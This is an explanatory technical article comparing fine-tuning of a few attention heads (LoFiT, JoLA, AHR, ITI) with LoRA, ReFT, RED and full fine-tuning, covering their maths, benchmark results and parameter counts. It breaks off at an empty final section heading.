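# Fine-tuning a few attention heads compared with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning

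## Attention heads, offsets and the methods compared

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Training it on examples of the desired output can teach it to answer questions in a new domain or stop repeating popular myths. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of computation and produces a second full-sized model to store. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) instead trains a small set of parameters and keeps the rest frozen. One PEFT method that trains very few parameters learns short vectors and adds each one to the output of a single attention head. Llama 2-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads. Published studies compare this method with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), ReFT (representation fine-tuning) and full fine-tuning.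 The methods act at different places inside the model, so understanding the comparisons requires some idea of what those places are.

### Inside a transformer layer

Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of its 32 layers adds another vector to this one. The running total at a token is called the residual stream, and h is its value at a given point. After the last layer, the model converts h at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

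A layer makes two additions. Multi-head attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, the paper that introduced the training of offsets at a selected set of heads, leave out the normalisation steps and describe a layer in a form that amounts to this, where a is the attention output:

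h′ = h + a + MLP(h + a)

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, 32 in Llama 2-7B. For each token, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from that token and the earlier ones. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the value vectors of the same tokens. This average is the head output z, a vector of 128 numbers. The layer then joins its 32 head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W^O, to produce the attention output, which has the same width as the residual stream.

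It is possible to cut W^O into 32 blocks, one for each head, so that the attention output becomes a sum:

a = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₃₂z₃₂

Each head therefore makes its own contribution to the residual stream, so editing a few heads doesn't change what the other heads in that layer contribute. Adding a vector v, called an offset, to z₅ changes the layer's attention output by exactly W₅v, whatever the text.

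### What each method changes

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient, the direction of change that makes the target text more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, object chiefly that the update has as many entries as the model, so every task needs a complete copy. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, each copy takes about 350 gigabytes, and a hundred tasks would take 35 terabytes.

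Their alternative rests on a hypothesis that the useful change to a weight matrix has a low rank, meaning that a few directions suffice to describe it. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and uses in its place

W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. A reduces an input x to r numbers, and B uses those numbers to mix r learned directions. The constant α sets the size of the edit. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. After training, adding the edit to W₀ lets the model run at its original speed. Hu and colleagues edited only attention matrices, but LoRA can apply to any weight matrix, and applying it to all of them at full rank would roughly recover the expressive range of full fine-tuning. LoRA results therefore depend on r and on the choice of matrices. Yin and colleagues used a rank of 8 on the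 query and value matrices.

Representation fine-tuning leaves the weight matrices alone and edits the hidden state h as it passes through the model. The main variant in *ReFT* (2024) is LoReFT, which replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here W is a small trained matrix, unrelated to the pretrained weights. The r rows of R are orthogonal unit vectors. Rh gives the coordinates of h along those rows, Wh + b gives their replacements, and Rᵀ maps the difference back to full width. Since RRᵀ is the identity, multiplying the edited vector by R yields exactly Wh + b, and the part of h orthogonal to the rows is unchanged. The formula comes from interpretability work, where researchers test what a subspace encodes by replacing a model's coordinates in it with those from a different input. LoReFT learns the replacement coordinates instead of taking them from another input.

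LoReFT acts only at chosen layers and on a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds does not grow with the length of the prompt. The user must tune these choices along with the other settings. In their own LoReFT runs, Yin and colleagues edited every layer, with ranks from 4 to 16 and one to five tokens at each end, and found the results very sensitive to such settings.

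RED (representation editing) is simpler. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, reasoned that editing a vector of n numbers takes on the order of n trained values, while editing the matrix that produces it takes on the order of n². In each layer RED replaces the output h of the feed-forward network with

s ⊙ h + b

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scaling vector s starts at all ones and the offset b at all zeros, so again the model starts unchanged. RED selects neither heads nor layers.

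Results labelled RED in different papers may come from edits to different parts of the network. RED's official code was not available when Yin and colleagues ran their experiments, so they wrote their own version and applied it to the outputs of all attention heads, which worked better in their trials than applying it to the feed-forward outputs. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, describe their RED baseline as acting on the feed-forward outputs.

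A head offset replaces z with z + v at a chosen head for every token, including those the model generates. The head budget, K, is the number of heads that receive a trained edit. LoFiT (Yin and colleagues) trains scalings to pick the heads, then trains the offsets. JoLA (Lai and colleagues) learns which heads to edit together with their offsets and scalings. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a still smaller edit, attention head reweighting (AHR), which multiplies each head's output by a single trained number.

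| Method | Edit | Where it acts | Does the edit vary with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W₀ → W₀ + ΔW | Every weight in the model | Yes |
| LoRA | W₀ → W₀ + (α/r)BA | Chosen weight matrices | Yes |
| LoReFT | h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Chosen layers and prompt tokens | Yes |
| RED | h → s ⊙ h + b | Every layer, every token | The scaling does, the offset does not |
| Head offset | z → z + v | K chosen heads, every token | No |

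Rank-1 LoRA adds one learned direction to a matrix's output, in an amount that depends on the input and may be positive, negative or close to zero. An offset also adds one direction, but always in the same amount. It can push the model towards something its existing weights already compute, such as a more cautious answer, but it cannot by itself apply one correction to one question and the opposite correction to another.

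This limit is real but easy to overstate, because the offset is constant only where it is added. Later layers contain nonlinear steps, so the same offset can change the output a lot for one prompt and hardly at all for another. How much a constant edit can achieve therefore has to be measured, and it may differ from task to task.

### The test sets

Nearly every comparison of head edits includes TruthfulQA. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for humans. Researchers now usually report two multiple-choice scores. For MC1, each question has one correct answer among four or five. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the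 question, without showing it the answers as a list. The question counts as right only if the correct answer has the highest probability, so guessing would yield 20% to 25%. For MC2, several answers are correct, and the score is the share of the total probability that falls on them, so a model can earn partial credit. In a separate generation track, judges rate free-form answers for truth and for informativeness. They rate informativeness because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truth.

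CLUTRR tests whether a model can work out how two characters in a short story are related by family. For example, if Anna's brother is Ben and Ben's son is Carl, then Carl is Anna's nephew. Every example has new characters, and *CLUTRR* (2019) stresses that the model therefore has to reason from the text and cannot draw on facts about known people. Yin and colleagues used only questions with two reasoning steps, with 300 examples for training and 450 for testing, and counted only exact matches as correct. The benchmark is still used on newer models, although *PBEBench* (2025) found a fairly narrow gap on it between models built for reasoning and others.

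MQuAKE began as a test of knowledge editing, which changes a single fact inside a model. Yin and colleagues adapted it by putting the changed fact in the prompt. For example, a question in this style could ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it stood in Rome. To answer, the model must use the false premise together with a true fact it has learned. They trained on 134 examples and tested on 864, again scoring answers by exact match.

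Lai and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 domains, including law and physics. Each question has ten answer options, so random guessing scores only 10%. The exam depends more on stored knowledge than the other three benchmarks do.

### From computed vectors to trained ones

The idea of adding vectors to a few heads gained attention through *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which involved no fine-tuning. The paper reported that a simple classifier trained on LLaMA-7B's internal activations separated true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model itself produced true ones, with a gap of 40%. If the model had the information but it failed to reach the output, a small shift in its activations might help it answer truthfully.

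Their method, ITI, works as follows. They split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each with a label of true or false, passed every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on four fifths of the pairs and checked it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these they took the direction θ that leads from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, and during generation they replaced z with

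z + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction and α is a strength that the user sets. They settled on 48 heads. Since the added term is constant, the edits within a layer add up to a single constant vector, however many heads they touch, and Li and colleagues point out that one can store it as the bias term of the layer's output matrix at almost no running cost. The same holds for trained offsets.

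With 5% of the questions as training data, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, and its combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, and with more of the questions available, the combined score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. These are large effects for an edit that trains only the probes. But putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better than ITI alone on LLaMA-7B, at 49.5%. Multiple-choice accuracy in the same experiment rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, so a model's written answers can change without much change in the probabilities it assigns to ready-made answers. When Li and colleagues raised α, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually fell.

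Two of their control experiments explain why others went on to train the vectors. Editing all heads produced a combined score of 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected heads, which suggests that the location of the edit matters. The choice of vector mattered at least as much. At the same selected heads, a random direction scored 31.2%, barely above the untouched model, and the direction the probe had learned scored 34.8%, well below the 42.3% for the difference between average activations. That difference was the best vector they tried, but it only summarises the activations, and its calculation doesn't use the text the model goes on to produce. Gradient descent can search directly for a vector that improves the output. Wu and colleagues drew that conclusion for RED from related work on steering vectors. BitFit, an earlier method that trains only a model's bias terms, was a precedent for the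 idea.

Yin and colleagues compared ITI's computed vectors with trained offsets, using ITI's probes to choose 3% of the heads in both cases. On Llama 2-7B, the MC1 score was 28.4% with no edit, 33.4% with computed vectors and 57.1% with trained offsets. On Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, the computed vectors lowered the score from 31.5% to 29.7%, while the trained offsets raised it to 56.7%. These results show that constant edits at a few heads can raise multiple-choice scores by much more than ITI does. They do not show that gradient descent finds a better "truth direction", because the training used pairs of true and false answers and so optimised something very close to what MC1 measures.

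## Training offsets at selected heads, step by step

In that experiment ITI's probes chose the heads. The full LoFiT method also learns where the offsets should go. It does this in a separate round of training, from which it keeps only a list of heads. The procedure that Yin and colleagues describe has six steps:

1. Freeze every original weight, and attach a vector of scalings, A, to every head in the model.
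2. Train the scalings on examples of the task, with a penalty that holds down their size.
3. Rank the heads by the norm (the length) of A and keep the top K.
4. Delete all the scalings, including those at the chosen heads.
5. Attach an offset v to each of the K heads and train the offsets on the same examples.
6. When the model runs, add the offsets at every token.

### Finding the heads

During selection, the output z of each head becomes

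(1 + A) ⊙ z

A has as many entries as z, 128 in Llama 2-7B, so training can raise or lower each entry of the head's output separately. The entries of A start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the model initially behaves almost exactly as it did before. Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

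The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values in A. It grows at the same rate for small and large changes, so an entry of A tends to stay near zero unless moving it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. If a head ends with an A of large norm, rescaling that head lowered the loss by more than it added to the penalty. Yin and colleagues found that a small penalty helped to identify a sparse set of useful heads.

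If λ is too large, nearly every A stays close to zero, and the order of the heads reflects little more than the random starting values. If λ is too small, many heads pick up moderate scalings and the cut-off at K becomes arbitrary. The right value also depends on the task. On Llama 2-7B, a grid search selected a λ ten times larger for CLUTRR than for TruthfulQA, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller. An easy way to check the ranking is to run selection twice with different random seeds. Yin and colleagues got approximately the same heads both times, so two very different lists are a reason to suspect the settings.

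### Training the offsets

Once the scalings are gone, each chosen head outputs z + v. The entries of v also start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001. Yin and colleagues trained the scalings and the offsets with AdamW, a common optimiser, and a weight decay of 0.01. On their three main tasks, they made five passes (epochs) through the training examples in batches of eight. On two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, they stopped after three epochs to keep the model from memorising facts.

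| Model and task | λ | Learning rate for scalings | Learning rate for offsets, 3% of heads | Learning rate for offsets, 10% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
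| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The learning rates for offsets are high, and mostly higher when fewer heads receive one. Yin and colleagues report that a small K needs a larger learning rate to make training stable, but they don't explain why. A low rate would probably also leave the offsets undertrained. AdamW rescales each gradient, so a parameter typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. MQuAKE's 134 training examples make 17 batches per epoch, or 85 steps over five epochs. In that time an entry of v can move about 0.4 at a rate of 0.005, and about 0.85 at 0.01. With 32 heads instead of 96, there are a third as many entries, so each has to move further to have the same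 total effect.

This makes it risky to copy training settings from another method. On the same tasks, Yin and colleagues found that the best learning rates for LoRA on Llama 2-7B were between 0.0001 and 0.001. At those rates, 85 steps would leave every entry of an offset within about 0.09 of zero. The same problem may affect published baselines. Lai and colleagues, who compare JoLA with LoFiT, list learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 for LoFiT with 32, 64 or 128 heads, and they average its results over five settings. Their models are newer, so the best rate may differ, but the lower rate is a twentieth of what Yin and colleagues used for 32 heads on Llama 2-7B.

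For MQuAKE and CLUTRR, the loss is cross-entropy on the correct answer. TruthfulQA needed something else, because Li and colleagues had found that supervised training on its questions and answers, done alone, sharply raised the model's loss on ordinary web text. Yin and colleagues therefore pair true answers with false ones and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the contrast between the two. Let y⁺ be the true answer, y⁻ the false one, p the probability under the edited model and p₀ the probability under the original. The loss for one pair is

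−log sigmoid( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.5, sets how sharply the loss responds. Before training the two models are almost identical, so the bracket is close to zero and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the edited model comes to favour the true answer over the false one by more than the original did. Computing p₀ takes no second copy of the model, since switching off the offsets restores the original.

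The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the true answer becomes less probable, as long as the false answer's log-probability falls more. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model will write better answers, and a user who cares about written answers has to read some.

Yin and colleagues' released code has one script per dataset, which runs head selection, offset training and evaluation on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The code supports only Gemma-7B and the two smaller Llama 2 models, using copies of their model files altered to hold the extra parameters. Using a newer model requires similar changes and a search for new settings.

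### What the offsets add up to

The effect of trained offsets on their own layer is easy to work out exactly. Let S be the set of chosen heads in a layer. As before, Wᵢ is the block of the output matrix W^O that belongs to head i, and the attention output a is the sum of Wᵢzᵢ over all heads. With offsets at the heads in S, it becomes

a′ = Σ Wᵢzᵢ + Σ_{i in S} Wᵢvᵢ = a + c

In the notation of Yin and colleagues, this is

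concat(z + v)W^O = concat(z)W^O + concat(v)W^O

with v set to zero at every head outside S. The proof uses only the fact that matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Neither Wᵢ nor vᵢ depends on the text, so c is the same vector at every token of every prompt.

As with ITI, a user can therefore store c as a bias term and delete the offsets. Llama 2's output matrices have no bias term, so the user has to enable one, but the edit then needs no special code. This also prevents a mistake that is easy to make with custom code, adding the offsets to the prompt but not to generated tokens.

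The derivation also shows that "fine-tuning a head" is a loose description, because the offset doesn't change which tokens its head attends to or what the head computes from them. The choice of head determines which layer receives the constant vector and the directions in which that vector can point. In Llama 2-7B, Wᵢ maps 128 numbers to 4,096, so the offset at a single head can reach at most a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Eight heads in the same layer can reach at most 1,024 dimensions. Training offsets at all 32 heads is equivalent to training an unrestricted bias vector for the layer, provided W^O is invertible.

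The edit begins to depend on the input immediately after this point. The layer's feed-forward network receives h + a + c in place of h + a, so the output of the layer changes by

c + [ MLP(h + a + c) − MLP(h + a) ]

The part in brackets differs from token to token because the network is nonlinear. In later layers, c also shifts the queries that heads compare with keys. If a query changes by δ, its dot product with a key k changes by δ·k, which varies across earlier tokens. A later head may therefore attend to different tokens even though c is constant.

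The effect of the offsets also depends on how certain the model already was, because the final conversion from scores to probabilities changes close predictions much more than settled ones. For example, if the offsets only raised one word's score by 2 before this conversion, a word with a probability of 50% would rise to 88%, while a word at 1% would rise only to 7%.

Yin and colleagues found signs that some of the learned pushes are of this direct kind. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into words to a vector from inside the model. Several offsets trained on CLUTRR gave words such as "cousin", "father" and "brothers", and one gave "descend", "family" and "relatives". Some offsets trained on TruthfulQA gave "actual", "except" and "rarely", which people use to qualify a claim. These examples are selected, and the lists also contain fragments with no obvious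 meaning. Still, the examples suggest that part of the gain on CLUTRR may come from making the model answer with a kinship term, which matters a lot when the test counts only exact matches.

The equality a′ = a + c requires W^O to be the only operation between the heads and the sum. Some newer architectures normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. In those models a bias term can still store c, but the size of its contribution after normalisation depends on a, which varies with the text.

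### How much the choice of heads adds

Yin and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing it with other ways of picking heads. They then trained offsets as before, at about 3% of the heads in each of their three models. The table gives the score for each task averaged over the models, with TruthfulQA scored by MC1.

| Heads that receive an offset | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
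| None (original model) | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Heads with the largest trained offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| ITI's heads | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT's heads | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

LoFiT's heads outperform random heads by 4.0 points on average and ITI's heads by 1.5. In each comparison, LoFiT's heads did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. But training offsets at random heads already raises the average from 38.5 to 69.4, which is nearly nine tenths of the 34.9 points that LoFiT adds to the original models.

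The gain from selecting heads also varies by task, from 6.4 points on TruthfulQA to 4.9 on MQuAKE and 0.5 on CLUTRR. The CLUTRR test has only 450 questions, so a score near 88% can vary by about 1.5 points by chance, and a gap of 0.5 is too small to show a real difference. The largest single gap was on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B, where random heads scored 46.6 and LoFiT's heads 58.1. The risk of skipping selection to save time therefore depends on the task and is hard to know in advance.

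Lai and colleagues object that LoFiT selects heads by training scalings but then trains offsets. The gradients show why this could matter. Let z be a head's output at some token and G the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The offset's gradient is the sum of G over tokens and examples, while the gradient for the scalings is the sum of z ⊙ G. Suppose one entry of z is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the rest, and the loss would fall equally in both cases if the entry moved further from zero. Increasing the scaling would lower the loss on every example, but the offset's gradients from the two halves would cancel, so it would learn nothing. A head like this would rank high during selection but benefit little from an offset.

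Yin and colleagues also tried the obvious fix, training offsets at every head and keeping the K heads with the largest ones. This averaged 69.9 (third row of results), barely above random heads, and did worse than random heads on TruthfulQA. They suspect that scalings overfit less during selection because they can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes, though this remains a guess. The result partly addresses the objection, since the mismatched criterion worked better than the simplest matched one. It doesn't show whether learning the heads and the edits together would do better still.

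Choosing whole layers works less well than the derivation might suggest. Yin and colleagues also ranked layers by how well a probe on all of a layer's heads recognised correct answers, and trained offsets at every head in the best layers. On Llama 2-7B, the budget of 32 heads fills exactly one layer, so the edit is a single constant vector that can point in any direction. This averaged 70.7, against 73.7 for LoFiT's heads. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, the layer-based choice scored 31.5, barely above the original model's 29.1. Being able to use any direction at one layer did not make up for the lack of edits at other layers.

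Heads selected for one task can work poorly on another. On TruthfulQA, using heads that LoFiT had selected for a different task lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points, and on Llama 2-13B those heads could do worse than random ones. The sets selected for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. CLUTRR was again the exception. It lost little accuracy with heads from other tasks, which fits with how little head selection affects it in general. For other tasks, it is safer to run selection again.

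### JoLA: learning the heads and the edits together

In LoFiT the user sets K, and the list of heads is final before offset training begins. Lai and colleagues designed JoLA to avoid both restrictions. Every head starts with a scaling vector m and an offset v, and its output becomes

(1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_v v

The gates g_m and g_v are single numbers between 0 and 1. When both are zero, the head behaves exactly as in the original model. Training has to find useful values of m and v while driving most gates to zero.

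An L0 penalty adds the number of open gates to the loss. Each open gate adds the same amount, whatever the size of its edit, whereas an L1 penalty also shrinks the edits that remain. The count has no useful gradient because it changes in whole-number steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because two gates at each of 1,024 heads can be open or closed in 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways.

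JoLA's solution comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, who wanted to delete weights from a network during training. They make each gate random and penalise the probability that it is open, which changes smoothly. Each gate has one trained parameter, φ. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

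s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + φ) / τ )

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

JoLA sets the temperature τ to 0.33. A low temperature puts s near 0 or 1 most of the time, but s can never equal either. The second line therefore stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, the limits that Louizos and colleagues use in their illustration, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The resulting gate follows the Hard-Concrete distribution, which has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1 and a continuous range in between through which gradients can flow.

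The gate is open whenever 1.2s exceeds 0.1. Solving for u gives the probability of that in closed form:

P(open) = sigmoid(φ + 2.4τ)

At a temperature of 0.33, a gate is open 98% of the time when φ = 3, 69% when φ = 0 and 10% when φ = −3. JoLA minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of all the gates' probabilities of being open. This sum, the expected L0 penalty, is the average number of edits applied.

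Gates close because this penalty always lowers φ, while the task raises φ only where an edit helps. The slope of the penalty is λP(1 − P), so it is strongest when a gate is equally likely to be open or closed, and weak when the gate is almost always one or the other. That tends to push gates to one end or the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to g_v is v·G, the product of the offset and the gradient at the head's output. If adding v helps on some examples and hurts on others, this product averages out to roughly zero, so nothing counteracts the penalty and the gate gradually closes. Lai and colleagues tracked this on OBQA, a set of science questions. Both kinds of gate were open at the first batch, and the probability of a closed gate rose during training.

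The JoLA paper describes the less relevant heads as dying off during training. A closed gate in JoLA removes only the edit, and the head keeps working as it did originally. The phrase could mislead readers who know the pruning literature, where a closed gate removes part of the network.

The same gradients show what can go wrong. While v is close to zero, v·G is tiny, so little counteracts the penalty pushing the gate closed. While the gate is at zero, v gets no gradient and cannot improve. If λ is too large early in training, gates can shut before their offsets have learned anything, which is a good reason to start with the gates open. If λ is too small, almost every head keeps its edit. Lai and colleagues found that JoLA did worse without gates, and they suspect that editing some heads disrupts the model. The user no longer picks K, but λ still controls, less directly, how many heads keep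 an edit.

They also tested using one gate per head, shared between the scaling and the offset, instead of two. The model still beat the original but did worse than with separate gates. In another experiment, offsets alone improved results more than scalings alone. This comparison supports LoFiT's use of offsets for the final edit, but it doesn't test LoFiT's use of scalings to find the heads.

After training, JoLA replaces each random gate with its expected value and drops the edits whose gates are then close to zero, so the remaining edits are fixed. The offsets, each v multiplied by its gate, again sum to one constant vector per layer, and the scalings multiply the columns of Wᵢ. A user can therefore fold these edits into W^O and a bias term, as with LoFiT.

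Lai and colleagues start from a learning rate of 0.0005, far below LoFiT's rates for offsets. This fits the pattern in LoFiT's settings, since all heads carry edits at the beginning. Their formula for lowering the rate includes the factor 0.1 raised to the power t. If t counted batches, the rate would fall at least tenfold with each batch and training would all but stop within a few steps, so anyone reimplementing the method should check in the released code what t stands for. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 examples took less than two hours on one graphics card for most tasks.

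### AHR: one number per head

AHR scales heads instead of adding offsets. Oikarinen and colleagues multiply each head's contribution to the residual stream by 1 + β, where β is a single trained number for each head that starts at zero (unrelated to the β in DPO). This is LoFiT's selection step with all the entries of A forced to be equal, and AHR keeps the scalings as the final edit. After training, the user replaces Wᵢ with (1 + β)Wᵢ, so the model runs at its original speed.

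AHR multiplies a head's output, so its effect varies with the input from the start. A change in β matters more on prompts where the head contributes more. But AHR can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a head already writes, so it cannot supply a direction that no head produces for the task. Oikarinen and colleagues found in early trials that AHR suited tasks with simple outputs, such as classification, better than tasks that need fine control over the text.

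The loss is cross-entropy on the answers plus λ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the L1 or L2 norm of all the β values in the model. The L2 norm is not squared, so it pulls the β values toward zero with the same total force, λ, however small they are. If the gradient from the training examples is weaker than λ, the best choice is to leave the model unchanged, which is a sensible default with only ten examples. With a squared penalty, the pull would fade near zero, and even weak evidence would produce some change.

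An L1 norm applies the same logic to each head separately and tends to leave only a few heads changed. On a film-review task with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy with the L1 and L2 versions never differed by more than about half a point. Oikarinen and colleagues used L2 for their main results and L1 when they wanted to see which heads had changed.

AHR learns one number, β, per head, so the result of training is easy to interpret. On Llama-3.2-1B, two heads in layer 15 received large positive values on all four tasks examined. Removing both heads (β = −1) lowered average accuracy from 70.68% to 66.81%, and doubling them (β = 1) raised it to 71.67%. Other heads changed for only one task. For example, one head in layer 14 gained weight only when the task was spotting phishing web addresses, and there it attended only to the label "Phishing" among the examples in the prompt. The heads LoFiT selected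 suggested that useful heads are mostly specific to a task. AHR's results suggest that some are useful across tasks, at least for classification from examples in a single small model.

Part of AHR's reported performance depends on how its training inputs are built. Each input contains ten solved examples, and the loss covers every answer, each predicted from the examples before it. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on two tasks, this raised accuracy by around 10 points over training on one example at a time, for every fine-tuning method they tried. With single-example training, none of the methods beat the original model with the examples in its prompt.

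Choosing the settings remains a weak point, since a user with ten labelled examples has none to spare for tuning. Oikarinen and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation. For each combination of learning rate, number of steps and λ, they train on four fifths of the examples and measure the loss on the rest, repeating until every example has been held out. With ten examples, each test set contains only two, so the selected settings are bound to be noisy. Accuracy also depended heavily on which examples were drawn at random, so they averaged every result over ten draws. Their grid includes zero training steps, so the procedure can return the original model when no amount of training lowers the loss on the held-out examples.

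## Counting the parameters each method trains

AHR trains one number per head, the smallest edit among these methods, and a small parameter count is the advantage their papers emphasize most. A reader can calculate the count from a model's dimensions with a few multiplications. Most published figures match the formulas, but some don't, and several headline ratios depend on what the researchers chose to count.

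### The count for Llama 2-7B

Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each head output has 128 entries, and the residual stream is 4,096 wide. An offset has one parameter for each entry of the head output it changes, so K offsets have 128 × K parameters. In their comparison with other fine-tuning methods, Yin and colleagues gave offsets to about 10% of the heads, which on this model is 96 heads and 12,288 parameters.

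RED trains two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each layer, 262,144 in all. The total is the same whether the vectors edit the feed-forward output or the joined head outputs, because both have 4,096 entries.

At rank 8, LoReFT trains two matrices, R and W, with 8 × 4,096 entries each, and a vector b with eight entries. That makes 65,544 parameters per layer, or 2,097,408 if it edits every layer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, gives the count for one edit as 2rn + 1, where r is the rank and n is the width. Since b has r entries, 2rn + r is more exact, but at rank 8 the two differ by seven parameters per layer.

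LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × 4,096 parameters in A and as many in B, or 65,536 for each weight matrix it adapts. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers therefore trains 4,194,304 parameters. Full fine-tuning trains about 6.74 billion, with roughly 202 million in each layer and another 262 million in the input embedding and output matrices.

| Method on Llama 2-7B | Parameters trained | Multiple of 96 offsets |
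|---|---|---|
| AHR, all heads | 1,024 | 0.08 |
| Offsets at 32 heads | 4,096 | 0.33 |
| Offsets at 96 heads | 12,288 | 1 |
| LoFiT, selection step and 96 offsets | 143,360 | 12 |
| RED | 262,144 | 21 |
| LoReFT, rank 8, every layer | 2,097,408 | 171 |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 4,194,304 | 341 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.74 billion | 548,000 |

These small numbers apply only to edits of a head's output. Some papers that describe fine-tuning a few heads train the weights inside them, which takes far more parameters. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) does this with a 10-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions. It trains the selected heads' shares of the query, key, value and output matrices, which comes to 1.57 million parameters per head and 113.3 million for 72 heads. In Llama 2-7B, the same method would train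 about 2.1 million parameters per head, compared with 128 for an offset.

### "20x to 200x fewer"

Yin and colleagues claim that LoFiT matches other methods while modifying 20 to 200 times fewer parameters, but their results table shows a wider range. On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT's final edit is 21 times smaller than RED's, 171 times smaller than LoReFT's and 341 times smaller than LoRA's. It is also 261 times smaller than LoRA's on Gemma-7B and 320 times smaller on Llama 2-13B.

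However, the comparison counts only the offsets. The selection step also trains 131,072 scalings, 128 for each of the 1,024 heads. Adding the 12,288 parameters in the 96 offsets brings the total to 143,360. That is 55% of RED's count and 3.4% of LoRA's, so the advantage is smaller than when only the offsets are counted. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, rounding the shares to half and 3%.

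Only the offsets remain in the finished model, so 12,288 is the right count of the trained parameters it keeps. The scalings are also relevant to how much freedom the method had to fit the training examples, because they were trained on the same examples, though they affect the result only through the choice of heads.

Whether LoFiT's parameter count includes both steps or only the final edit also affects which baselines are fair. Yin and colleagues include a version of RED that edits only the second half of the layers and describe it as matched to LoFiT in parameters. This version trains 131,072 parameters, which is close to LoFiT's total for both steps but more than ten times the size of its final edit.

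### Reported counts that do not fit the formulas

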